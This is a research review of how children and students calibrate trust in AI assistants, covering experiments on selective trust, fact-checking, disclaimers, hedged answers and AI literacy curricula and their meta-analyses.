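By about five, children seem to care more about whether a source is accurate than whether it is human. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) summarises a study in which five-year-olds preferred to learn from a competent robot over an incompetent person, while three-year-olds had no preference. Whether the robot looked like a person or a truck made no difference. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), a conference abstract, reports much the same change between three and five. This suggests that a parent probably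 has to be right for a schoolchild to believe her, though a toddler may believe her whatever her record.

Stower, Kappas and Sommer also found that 111 children aged 3 to 6 sided with a person or a robot depending on which had been right. When both had been right, the children leaned towards the robot. They also tended to think that an inaccurate person, but not an inaccurate robot, was doing things on purpose.

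In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) studied how trust changes during a game. They had 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults play with either a robot or a woman on video. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three names for a strange object, the player chose a name, and the game showed whether the partner and the player were right. The partner was right for the first four rounds and wrong for the last four. After a wrong answer, the partner admitted a mistake, with or without an apology, or gloated about having misled the player.

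About 61% of children followed the first suggestion from their partner, a robot or a woman, before they had any reason to trust that partner. After the partner's first mistake, between 57% and 68% still followed the next suggestion, depending on the group. After the second mistake, only 7% to 43% did. Children trusted the robot and the woman about equally overall. *Shall I Trust You* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) likewise found no substantial difference between human and robot playmates when children gained, lost and regained trust in them.

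Older children were less trusting than younger children or adults. They were more cautious even in the rounds when the partner was right, so some of their scepticism was general and made them miss correct answers. After an apology, however, they kept trusting a robot for longer than a person. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children may hear a person's apology as just politeness and a robot's as sincere. This matters to parents because a chatbot's apology does not make its next answer more accurate.

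The game rewarded children for giving up on their partner, since every suggestion after the fourth was wrong. A real assistant's mistakes are scattered among right answers. If it is wrong 5% of the time at random, two consecutive answers will both be wrong once in 400 pairs, and a child who then stopped believing it would mostly be rejecting correct answers. These experiments show that children notice a run of errors, but not that they can pick out the occasional wrong answer from a usually accurate source.

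A single mistake may not affect trust at all. Guerrero and colleagues included a question that everyone could answer, about the sound dogs make, for which either the teacher or the website gave a nonsense word. The seven-year-olds and adults trusted that source no less on the next questions. The ten-year-olds favoured it *more*, which is hard to explain. Some may have taken the word for a joke, or ignored the sources and chosen the answer that sounded better. (Only 22 of the ten-year-olds had shown a consistent preference beforehand, so the closer analysis of who changed their minds rests on very few children.)

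Some children also use "trustworthy" to mean something other than accurate. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built chatbots. Some of those aged 10 to 13 deliberately made one that gave wrong answers and still called it trustworthy, because it did what they had built it to do. Asking these children whether they trust ChatGPT wouldn't tell us much about whether they expect it to be right.

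### Exposure to falsehoods and the habit of checking

A child can use a source's record only if she knows which source she is dealing with. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) asked 37 children aged 6 to 10 whether texts and pictures came from a teacher or a "SmartBot". The children were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, and leaned towards saying "teacher". Adults were right 59% of the time. The material came from older AI models, so newer content may be even harder to identify. However, knowing that a text came from AI wouldn't show whether it was true. A child can also respond to how reliable her surroundings are in general.

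*Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 122 children. The experiments recorded how much evidence each child gathered before deciding, which is a closer measure of reliance than asking a child to choose between two speakers.

In the first experiment, researchers met 60 children aged 4 to 6 in parks around San Francisco. Each child used a touchscreen e-book with 12 statements about animals and judged whether each statement was right. Every statement was true for half of the children, while the rest saw a version in which four were plainly false, such as "Zebras have red and green stripes". The pictures were always accurate, so children could see the mistakes even if they knew nothing about the animals.

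The next chapter was about aliens called zorpies. It stated that all zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses, and showed 20 of them in dark glasses. A child could tap a zorpie to remove its glasses, and after each tap she could accept the statement, reject it or check another zorpie. All 20 had three eyes.

Children who had seen only true statements checked an average of 2.17 zorpies, while those who had seen some false ones checked 6.63. A few checked all 20, but the difference remained when the researchers counted any number above eight as eight. In the end, 57 of the 60 children correctly accepted the statement, so the false animal facts had mostly made them check more zorpies rather than reject the statement.

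In the second experiment, 62 children aged 4 to 7 saw what looked like search results, each read in a different voice. The share of false statements was 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group. Children checked more zorpies when they had heard more false statements, even though no single speaker was responsible for them. Older children adjusted more to the share of false statements than younger ones.

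Four children wrongly rejected the statement about zorpies, and all four were among the 24 who had seen mostly false statements (60% or 80%). Four children are too few to establish an effect, but the result suggests that a very unreliable environment could make some children not only check claims but also reject true ones.

The test claim, that all zorpies have three eyes, was true in both experiments, so no child caught a falsehood about zorpies. Orticio and colleagues simulated what would have happened if some zorpies had not had three eyes. They used the number of zorpies each child in the first experiment had checked to calculate how often that child would have found an exception. Children who had encountered falsehoods would have found exceptions more often than the other children, whether 10% or 40% of zorpies lacked three eyes.

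The arithmetic is simple for the rarest case, in which two of the 20 are exceptions. A child who checks $k$ different zorpies at random finds at least one exception with probability

$$1-\frac{(20-k)(19-k)}{20\times19}$$

This is about 19% for two checks and about 59% for seven. Extra checking therefore makes a big difference when the exceptions are rare, provided each check gives a clear answer.

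### Whether to shield children from error

Orticio and colleagues argue that heavily filtered services may leave children too trusting, because the children who had seen no falsehoods checked least. They think some mistakes that children can detect and check would be useful practice, though they don't suggest flooding children with misinformation.

The argument is plausible, but a child who has heard only true statements is right to save time by checking less. The habit becomes risky when she applies it to a less reliable source or subject. The experiments didn't test this, since the zorpies appeared only moments after the animal facts, in the same e-book or search engine. They also didn't test error rates between 0% and 20%, where a good assistant's error rate on ordinary homework probably falls.

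Research on adults gives reasons for caution. Orticio and colleagues cite a finding that exposure to blatant misinformation made adults less susceptible to subtler kinds, but recent attempts to replicate that finding failed. They also cite evidence that adults who see a mostly false news feed become more likely to call true headlines false.

The biggest limit is that the game made checking so easy. Each check took one tap, all the evidence was on the screen, and the child could trust what she saw. A child who doubts a chatbot's account of the Thirty Years' War has to know where to look, understand what she finds and decide whether that source is more reliable than the chatbot. Orticio and colleagues conclude that teaching children where to find evidence and how to weigh it may do more good than working on their scepticism.

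The false animal facts were also easy to spot. A child who never notices a mistake has no reason to check the next answer. An adult can point out the mistake, as some classroom workshops do, and show her how to look up the correct answer.

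## Warnings, short lessons and disclaimers tested on reliance

The easiest way to try to make young people careful with an AI assistant is to tell them that it makes mistakes. ChatGPT always displays a notice saying this, and a school could give a page of explanation to a whole year group in one morning. Very few researchers have tested how such messages affect school students' acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The most relevant trial, from Estonia, had discouraging results.

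### A four-minute lesson in Estonia

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, ran an online experiment in October 2024 with 36 students aged 18 or 19 in their last year of high school. They randomly assigned each student to read one of two texts. Nineteen students read a lesson that explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, described its limits and risks, showed screenshots of real mistakes and gave tips on using it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. On average, students spent 4.3 minutes on the lesson and just under a minute on the introduction.

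Everyone then worked through eight maths puzzles from a competition for seventh and eighth graders. Below each puzzle was a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was wrong for four of the eight. Students said whether they would use ChatGPT's answer, and those who said no chose from four other answers. Puppart and Aru had picked wrong solutions that looked trustworthy at first but contained errors a careful reader could find. In one of them, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its conclusion.

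Students who had read the lesson on using ChatGPT wisely accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% for the others, a statistically significant difference.

| | With the lesson | Without the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 48 of 76 (63.2%) | 55 of 68 (80.9%) |
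| Wrong answers accepted | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |
| Correct decisions | 57.2% | 62.5% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.15 | −0.51 |

The gap between how often students accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was 10.5 percentage points narrower in the lesson group than in the comparison group. Half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, so a student who accepted everything, rejected everything or tossed a coin would have made correct decisions about 50% of the time. The lesson group did only seven points better. Based on the group averages, the lesson group was also half as able to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') and less ready to accept any answer (c).

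The students also gained few marks by doubting ChatGPT. Across both groups, they rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then picked the right one only 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Overall, 125 of their 288 answers were correct, compared with the 144 they would have got right by accepting every answer ChatGPT gave.

That comparison is a little unfair to the students. Puppart and Aru had removed ChatGPT's answer from the list of alternatives to stop students from automatically clicking "no" and then picking it anyway, so a student who wrongly rejected a right answer could no longer choose it. But the 32% doesn't depend on this, and it suggests that these students needed help solving the puzzles at least as much as a warning.

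### How much one small trial can show

With 36 students, the averages are very imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the lesson's true effect on how often students accepted wrong answers could be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. (The published p-value of .236 looks one-sided, and the usual two-sided test would give about .47.) The trial did not show that the lesson reduced over-reliance, but it was too small to support the title's claim that the lesson "does not reduce" it. The narrower gap in the lesson group could also be due to chance.

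The significant result has its own weaknesses. It rests on 28 rejected right answers in one group and 13 in the other, and 31 of those 41 rejections came from two of the four puzzles. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had skimmed the lesson in under 30 seconds. That's understandable, but it left only the more patient readers in the lesson group, whereas a class given the text would also include students who skim it.

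Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made students generally averse to ChatGPT, because that should have reduced over-reliance too. But with so few students, general aversion is hard to rule out. A lesson that lowered acceptance of all answers, right or wrong, by about 12 points could quite easily have produced the trial's results.

The timing data are also consistent with general scepticism. Students who took longer over ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that slow thinking protects against over-reliance. But students who took longer over the right answers also rejected more of them (+0.35). Perhaps the slower students were the ones who tried to solve the puzzles themselves.

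The lesson group felt better informed than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations. These students probably already knew that it makes mistakes. If so, the lesson may have helped so little with wrong answers because it reminded students of this general fact when they needed a way to find specific mistakes.

The artificial error rate matters in the opposite direction, because it hides some of the cost of scepticism. Suppose the students had kept the same habits with an assistant that was right 95% of the time. Without the lesson, they would have made the correct decision on 79% of answers, and with it on 63%. The difference between the groups grows from 5 points to 16, since nearly every rejection is now a mistake. (Real students would presumably adjust to a better assistant, at least somewhat.)

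*Do Students Rely on AI?*, a 2025 field study, gives some idea of which mistakes are common when researchers don't plant errors in the AI's answers. It analyzed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT to answer quiz questions. In 46 cases the student ignored correct suggestions and answered wrongly, and in 13 the student followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer. The most frequent outcome, with 66 cases, was that the student followed correct guidance and still answered wrongly. A warning about ChatGPT's errors would have targeted the least common of these three problems.

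The Estonian trial also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Today's leading assistants would seldom get puzzles for 14-year-olds wrong, and the mistakes they do make, such as giving outdated details or answering questions with a false premise, are often impossible to find by rereading the reasoning. The overall rate at which students in the trial accepted wrong answers, 52%, is therefore a poor estimate of how often students are misled now. The comparison between the two groups is more likely to apply to current assistants, if it holds up in a larger sample.

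### Texts and disclaimers that helped adults

Puppart and Aru contrast their result with earlier experiments in which short texts worked. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) cautioned people that an AI model performs worse on data unlike its training data, which significantly reduced over-reliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) reported that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, as better calibration requires.

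They also cite an experiment with disclaimers, but its results are less favourable than they suggest. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 American adults with an average age of 43. Each answered two hard logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

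One group saw a reminder after every piece of advice to verify it because the assistant might lack context. On the logic questions, people who saw this disclaimer switched to right answers slightly more often than those who didn't (71% against 66%) and to wrong answers less often (44% against 56%). On the jars, the disclaimer made people a little less likely to move towards the advice, whether or not it was better than their own guess. Another group saw advice with coloured highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. They were more reluctant to accept both right and wrong answers to the logic questions.

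Each cell in the table gives the figure for people who got no warning, then the figure for those who did. For the jars, "accepted" means moving more than halfway towards the advice.

| Test | Right or better advice accepted | Wrong or worse advice accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian lesson, maths puzzles | 81%, 63% | 56%, 49% | 0.73, 0.37 |
| Disclaimer, logic questions | 66%, 71% | 56%, 44% | 0.26, 0.70 |
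| Disclaimer, jars | 80%, 74% | 61%, 53% | 0.56, 0.57 |
| Highlighting, logic questions | 66%, 52% | 56%, 38% | 0.26, 0.36 |

Only the disclaimer on the logic questions appears to have improved discrimination substantially. On the jars, the same disclaimer made people more cautious but did not change discrimination (d'). Bo, Wan and Anderson conclude that such measures reduce over-reliance but generally fail to improve appropriate reliance, and they treat the logic result as an exception.

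This exception may be due to chance. The researchers compared the ratio of good to bad acceptance 12 times, across three kinds of message and several ways of scoring, and only this comparison reached significance (p = .04). One such result in 12 would not be surprising even if the messages had no effect on the ratio. The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve people's final scores.

If the successes with adults are real, several differences could explain them. Bo, Wan and Anderson's participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, so they had something to compare it with. The researchers note that answering first is itself a way to make people think harder. The Estonian students saw the puzzle and ChatGPT's solution together, much as a student does when she pastes her homework into a chatbot.

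The disclaimer also appeared with each answer, while the Estonian lesson came once, before the puzzles. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Morrill and Noetel's text was a single lesson too. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in the older experiments, but the adults who saw the disclaimer also got advice from a ChatGPT model.

Unlike the other texts, Chiang and Yin's described a condition under which the system does worse, and parents could do the same. A person can check whether the case in front of her meets that condition, while a general warning like "ChatGPT sometimes makes reasoning errors" gives her nothing to look for. This explanation is a guess, because none of these experiments compared specific warnings with general ones.

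### Disclaimers in real classes

Two experiments took place in ordinary courses, where students had a reason to care about the answers. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave a GPT-4 tutor to 199 students on a university databases course in Canada. For about half, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to double-check. Students answered the first assignment question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help.

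The question was hard and many of the tutor's explanations were poor. On average, revising lowered students' scores by 0.1 out of 1, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. About 42% of those who saw the disclaimer left their answer alone, compared with 36% of the others. Bo, Kumar and colleagues say that disclaimers "may" reduce over-reliance.

But a student who ignored the tutor would also have done well on that question, so the result doesn't show that the disclaimer helped students tell the tutor's correct answers from its wrong ones. In their comments, some students objected to having to check the tutor's accuracy themselves and wanted someone else to be responsible for it, which is reasonable when a university provides the software.

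The only experiment of this kind with younger schoolchildren took place at a school in Tokyo. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied 252 seventh graders, aged 12 and 13, who practised equations with a program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. Three times, some of the children saw a pop-up saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw a pop-up that only asked them to read his messages carefully. This was a sensible comparison because any pop-up might make children more attentive.

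The children who had been told that Maddox could be wrong asked him for more hints than the other children did, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. They made about as many errors and took about as long. The warning doesn't seem to have discouraged them from using the tutor, as general scepticism would. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that these children may have wanted a second hint to clarify a doubtful first one, or that the warning made them less sure of themselves. Children who clicked through the hints just to reach the answer would also produce these figures.

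Maddox never made a mistake because the researchers had written all his hints in advance, so the experiment can't show whether warned children would have caught one. It does show a problem with warnings that the Estonian trial couldn't, since a child who responds to doubt by asking the same source again hasn't checked anything. Many students missed the final maths test because classes were cancelled, so it's also unclear whether the extra hints helped the children learn.

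### Notices about where an answer comes from

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 German adults a chat in which a fictional chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of the participants first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots made far more difference than the disclaimer.

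Fifty-five percent of participants failed the check on whether they had taken in what they were told about the data sources, so many probably hadn't noticed the disclaimer. Excluding everyone who failed didn't change the result. The null result isn't necessarily bad, because the chatbot's answers were all correct and participants would have been wrong to trust them less. The experiment can't show how the disclaimer would have affected trust in false answers, or whether anyone would have acted on them.

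Labels that simply identify something as AI-generated can raise or lower trust. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested such labels in June 2025 on 60 students aged 15 to 18 at a high school in Henan, China. The students looked at replies from AI accounts to social media posts, and at news posts illustrated with AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, one saw short labels and one saw longer ones. On the news posts, the longer label included an explanation of how AI makes such images and a request to judge with care.

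The short label made students trust the AI accounts more and feel more ready to talk to them, but the same kind of label on the news posts lowered trust. The longer label made students less willing to share the news, and under the chat replies it did no better than no label. The students' general trust in AI, rated at the end, hardly changed.

These results come from 54 usable questionnaires, about 18 students per group, which asked for ratings rather than decisions about whether claims were true or false. Half of the news texts were real and half were fake, so a label that lowered trust in the posts overall may have made students doubt true stories too. For the chat replies, half of the posts were about personal feelings, and telling students that the sympathetic reply came from a machine did not put them off. A parent's reminder that "it's only an AI" may therefore not discourage a teenager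 from confiding in a chatbot.

### Lessons that lower trust

A short lesson can lower trust without being particularly good. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a game they built in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word, copies example answers, and then learns to pick the replies people prefer. About half of the 274 American adults in the experiment played the game, and the rest watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

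Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale among the players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among those who watched the video. The two falls were not significantly different. Fan and colleagues think both groups became warier because both lessons mentioned AI's limitations. If they had tested only the game, they might have credited it with the drop, even though trust fell almost as much after the history video. A school that surveys its students before and after an AI lesson, with no comparison group, could easily make this mistake.

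The game did have its own effect on behaviour. Afterwards, each participant talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to a children's charity, hand over money for no good reason or book a particular hotel. The players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group. If half of the video group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the players would have been. So knowledge about how AI works can change what people do even when it has no separate effect on how much they say they trust it.

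However, resisting persuasion is different from judging answers, and the players were also somewhat less likely to give to the charity. Players who did pay gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no good cause than the comparison group did, which hints that they were telling the two apart. But the study randomized only who played the game, not who paid, so the amounts are weaker evidence than the overall effect.

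Lower trust isn't necessarily better, either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, found the same trade-off as the study of doctors. People who trusted the chatbot more did better when its answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

### Answers that express doubt

A notice under every answer can prompt a student to check more carefully, but it doesn't help her decide which answers to check. She may also stop noticing it. Bo, Wan and Anderson point to alarm fatigue, people's tendency to ignore warnings that repeatedly prove unfounded, and suggest that fixed disclaimers may work best on new or occasional users.

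An assistant that expresses doubt only about some answers could do better than a fixed notice. Suppose it gets 95 of 100 questions right, and hedges on four of its five wrong answers and five of its right ones. A student who looks up only the nine hedged answers will find four of the five mistakes. She would have to look up about 80 answers chosen at random to find as many. If the assistant hedged at random, or on everything, its doubts would be no more useful than the fixed notice.

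Studies with real users are fairly encouraging. Ozturk and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and others (2026) in which learners often missed a chatbot's errors because they trusted it too much or had too much to read. The learners adopted wrong answers less often when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. Bo, Kumar and colleagues cite evidence from Kim and others (2024) that phrases such as "I'm not sure" reduce over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that the Kim experiment used medical questions and tested both first-person and impersonal wording on incorrect answers.

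The highlighting in Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment was less successful. It mostly made people more reluctant to accept any answer, and they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. It marked the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, which should have been more informative than a fixed disclaimer. But that uncertainty can be about how to word a true sentence, so the highlighted words may have been a poor guide to what was false.

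Children may not welcome hedged answers. When Ozturk and colleagues let young people set how confident their own chatbots sounded, the 10- to 13-year-olds chose significantly higher confidence than the 14- to 18-year-olds. The two age groups attended different workshops, so the difference may not be due to age. But if younger children prefer a chatbot that sounds sure, someone will have to teach them that a chatbot's admission of uncertainty is useful.

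Srinivasan and Thomason tested messages that depended on the user's level of trust. In their experiments with doctors and laypeople, the assistant gave reasons for its recommendation when trust was low, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was high. They report that this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but a pause when trust was low did not reduce under-reliance.

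Tailoring the message to a student's level of trust works because a student who doubts everything needs the opposite message from one who believes everything, and a general warning pushes both in the same direction. It is hard to tell which student is which. Srinivasan and Thomason relied on people's own trust ratings because their attempts to infer trust from behaviour weren't accurate enough.

### Warnings from a child's own parent or teacher

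A parent might be rather good at telling a credulous child from a suspicious one, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether a warning from a child's own parent or teacher changes which chatbot answers the child accepts. In Tokyo the warning came from a pop-up, in Estonia from a web page and in Canada from the tutor's own replies. In the experiments on television and advertising, adults commented in person, but researchers measured what children thought of a programme or product.

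The results of written warnings could underestimate what a parent can do. Greussing and colleagues' participants mostly failed to take in a disclaimer from a stranger, and a parent is harder to overlook. A parent can also repeat the warning, use an example from recent homework, and notice when a child has become so wary that they need encouragement instead. A pop-up also can't give young people practice at judging answers, as a French classroom workshop has done.

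These studies could also overestimate the effect of a warning from a parent or teacher. The researchers' texts accurately described the assistant participants were using, whereas a parent's advice may be out of date. Teenagers may resent advice from a parent that they would accept from a screen, if the television researchers are right about reactance. Ten-year-olds in Spain only moderately favoured their own science teacher over a website, so even a well-liked teacher's warning may count for less than adults expect.

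A simple experiment could settle this. Researchers could randomly assign parents to give a general warning, name a specific weakness, or say nothing about accuracy. A week later, the children would answer homework questions with an assistant, and the researchers would count how many right and wrong answers the children accepted and how many they looked up. The delay matters because every result in the Estonian trial came from the same sitting as the lesson.

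The experiment would need many families, though. Suppose children normally accept half of the wrong answers and a parent's warning lowers this to 40%. If each child sees 20 answers and only one is wrong, roughly as with a good assistant, researchers would need about 390 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting more errors would reduce the number of children needed, but then, as in Estonia, suspicion would do the children much less harm than it does at home.

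## What AI literacy curricula teach and how their success is measured

The lesson in the Estonian trial took students about four minutes. Schools can spend far longer teaching about AI, and international bodies, universities and nonprofits have produced frameworks and lesson plans for them. Nearly all of these call for critical thinking about AI. Fewer have students practice deciding whether a particular answer is right, and researchers who evaluate the lessons seldom measure those decisions.

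### What the frameworks ask students to do

The newest international framework is *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), also called the AILit Framework. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission released a draft in May 2025 and the final version in June 2026. Rowe (2026), in an announcement with the same title, reports that over 2,000 people from more than 100 countries commented on the draft. They wanted something teachers could use in existing subjects, and the final version is a set of competences and activities to choose from rather than a course. This makes its use hard to measure, since a school can use one activity and ignore the rest.

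Of the AILit Framework's 19 competences, the closest to calibrated trust is "Evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected". At the basic level, students learn why and how to verify AI outputs, for example by comparing an AI's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught. At the intermediate level, they check outputs against trusted sources. In the suggested activity, small groups plan a tourist's visit to their hometown and find out whether the AI's restaurant recommendations are outdated or invented. At the advanced level, students have to justify their decisions, such as which of several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event to include in a report.

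This standard is better than most advice on AI because it includes accepting an answer as an option. "Revised" also covers partly right answers, which a count of right and wrong answers leaves out. But none of the levels covers when checking is worth the time, so a student who verified everything would meet the standard.

Another competence, deciding whether a task suits AI at all, partly fills that gap. The teacher names everyday tasks, and for each one students go to one of four corners of the classroom to show whether they think AI should do it alone, AI should help a person, a person should do it without AI, or they are undecided. They then defend their choices to classmates who chose differently. This gives them practice judging by the kind of task, which is all they can go on before seeing an answer. The exercise depends on someone knowing which tasks suit AI, which can change from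 year to year.

UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, published an AI competency framework for students in 2024. Its 12 competencies cover a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and the design of AI systems. None of the 12 headings is about judging an AI's answers. The closest are probably "human agency" and "safe and responsible use", which are more about who stays in charge and how to avoid harm.

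AI4K12, an American initiative that predates ChatGPT, organises its teaching around five "big ideas": perception, representation and reasoning, learning, natural interaction, and societal impact. Most of this is about how AI systems work, and a student could master all five without having to decide whether to believe a chatbot.

*An Effectiveness Study of Teacher-Led AI Literacy Curriculum in K-12 Classrooms* (Zhang, Lee and Moore, 2024) evaluated an AI course taught by ordinary classroom teachers. Students came to understand AI concepts better, recognised how AI was relevant to their lives and felt empowered to thrive in an age of AI. These are reasonable aims, but a student who feels empowered may still rely on AI too much or too little.

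Mah's 60-minute Stanford lesson, *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, is at the other extreme. It teaches students lateral reading, fact-checkers' habit of leaving a page to see what other sources report, and has them use it to check the accuracy of AI responses.

### A science lesson in detail

*AI Literacy in Practice* is a teacher's guide to one of the AILit Framework's sample lessons, which is for grades 7 to 10 and takes one or two class periods. The teacher begins by showing two diagrams of scientific processes, one made by a person and one by AI. The class guesses which is which and discusses why AI might help or cause problems in explaining science. Students then say when they have used AI and how they decide whether its output is "good enough" for the task.

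Next, students go online and write prompts to get material for a science poster, evaluate and improve the AI's output, and cite sources. Afterwards they discuss why the AI might have produced an incorrect formula or a fake citation, and whether the wording of their prompts contributed. Each student describes one AI error they found and how they corrected it, and says when not to rely on AI for scientific content.

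The teacher closes by telling students that AI outputs come from pattern recognition rather than understanding, that better prompts don't guarantee accuracy, that detecting errors takes scientific knowledge, and that they should never share private information with an AI.

Strengths include having students work on a real task and making the point about scientific knowledge, which many lessons miss. That point fits the Estonian results, where most students who rejected a wrong answer couldn't find the right one.

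Asking each student to describe one error is a problem, though. Suppose the AI gets 95% of its claims right and a student uses ten of them in her poster. If errors are spread at random, there is a 60% chance that all ten are correct. In a class of 30, about 18 students would have no error to describe, and some would presumably object to a correct claim to finish the exercise. The lesson has no question about a surprising claim that a student checked and correctly accepted. Adding one would be easy, and it would stop the lesson from rewarding only suspicion.

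### Explanation, warning and practice

The lesson combines an explanation of how models work, examples of what goes wrong, and practice in checking answers. Each part helps a student in a different way when she next reads an answer.

| Content | Example | What it offers for the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| How models work | Discussing why "AI thinks" is misleading | A reason why any answer could be wrong |
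| What goes wrong | Learning that AI can invent citations | A kind of answer to doubt, if the example is still current |
| Practice in checking | Comparing restaurant tips with other sources | A way to find out whether it is right |

Teaching students how a language model works doesn't necessarily make them better at checking its answers. A model produces "the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648" and "the Thirty Years' War ended in 1658" in the same way, by predicting likely text. A student who understands this knows that a date could be wrong, but not which one is. If she responds by doubting both, she has become more sceptical but no better at telling correct dates from incorrect ones.

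The AILit Framework states in its background notes that AI simulates critical thinking and originality but lacks them. Whether or not this is true philosophically, it doesn't reliably predict how accurate an assistant's answers will be. A teenager might reasonably conclude from it that an assistant will fail at hard maths, and reject many correct solutions.

Haritz and colleagues disagree with this pessimism about explanation. They argue that people who lack an accurate picture of a system fall back on superficial cues and prior attitudes. In their example, children sort animal cards by visible features, draw the sorting rules as a tree and then write them as a program. If the program classifies a bat as a bird, a child can trace the error to a rule about wings.

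They also think schools have hardly tried this. In a review they cite of 126 school activities on machine learning, almost 60% of the coded entries for supervised learning, a common type, involved only using a system without seeing inside it, pressing buttons or deploying a finished model. Open-ended creation appeared twice. In another review, which covered 133 activities, only about 3% dealt with both the technical and the social side of the same algorithm.

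So explanations may have a poor record partly because they were shallow. I still expect the animal program to transfer badly to chatbots, because nobody can trace a wrong date in a chatbot's answer to a rule in the same way.

Explaining how AI models work probably helps students most when it lets them predict which answers are more likely to be wrong. For example, a student who knows that a model learned from text collected up to a certain date has a reason to check its answer about last night's election and to worry less about its answer on photosynthesis, at least when the assistant hasn't searched the web.

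*Helping kids question what AI tells them*, a two-page tip sheet for parents from the American think tank Brookings, combines all three kinds of content. It explains that AI predicts words without assessing whether they are true, and warns that about a third of one OpenAI model's answers to factual questions about people contained false information. That figure comes from a 2025 article, and such warnings go out of date quickly.

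Brookings suggests a better activity for children aged 10 to 14. Parent and child ask an AI a factual question, such as how photosynthesis works or whether it snowed in Boston last week, then find a credible source to confirm the answer. A chatbot is more likely to get one of these questions wrong than the other, so trying both could show a child where checking matters. But Brookings also advises checking at least three other reliable sources before using information from AI. Few children will do that for every homework question, and the advice is the same however likely the chatbot is to be wrong.

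A short study, *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), compared instruction about AI with hands-on experience, in groups of roughly 60 to 70 people. Instruction improved attitudes to AI (from 3.43 to 3.70) and AI literacy scores (from 3.64 to 3.86). Experience also raised literacy scores and, unlike instruction, raised people's awareness of their own thinking (from 3.57 to 3.95). The outcome closest to checking an answer was regulation, meaning how people monitor and adjust their thinking as they work. Neither approach improved it significantly, but the small gains (0.11 and 0.08) only just missed significance, so a modest benefit is possible.

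### What the meta-analyses measure

AI lessons look very successful by the usual standards of education research. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis published in October, pooled 57 results from 16 articles and found an average benefit of 0.89 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.24). A benefit of that size would put the typical student who took the lessons ahead of about 81% of students who didn't.

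South Korea started early and has enough research for its own synthesis. *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms* (2024) covers 64 studies from 2019 to 2023 and reports almost the same average effect, 0.90. The effect was large for cognitive outcomes and medium for affective ones, such as attitudes. This is the best available evidence on a national effort, but it pools separate classroom studies and doesn't evaluate national policy as a whole.

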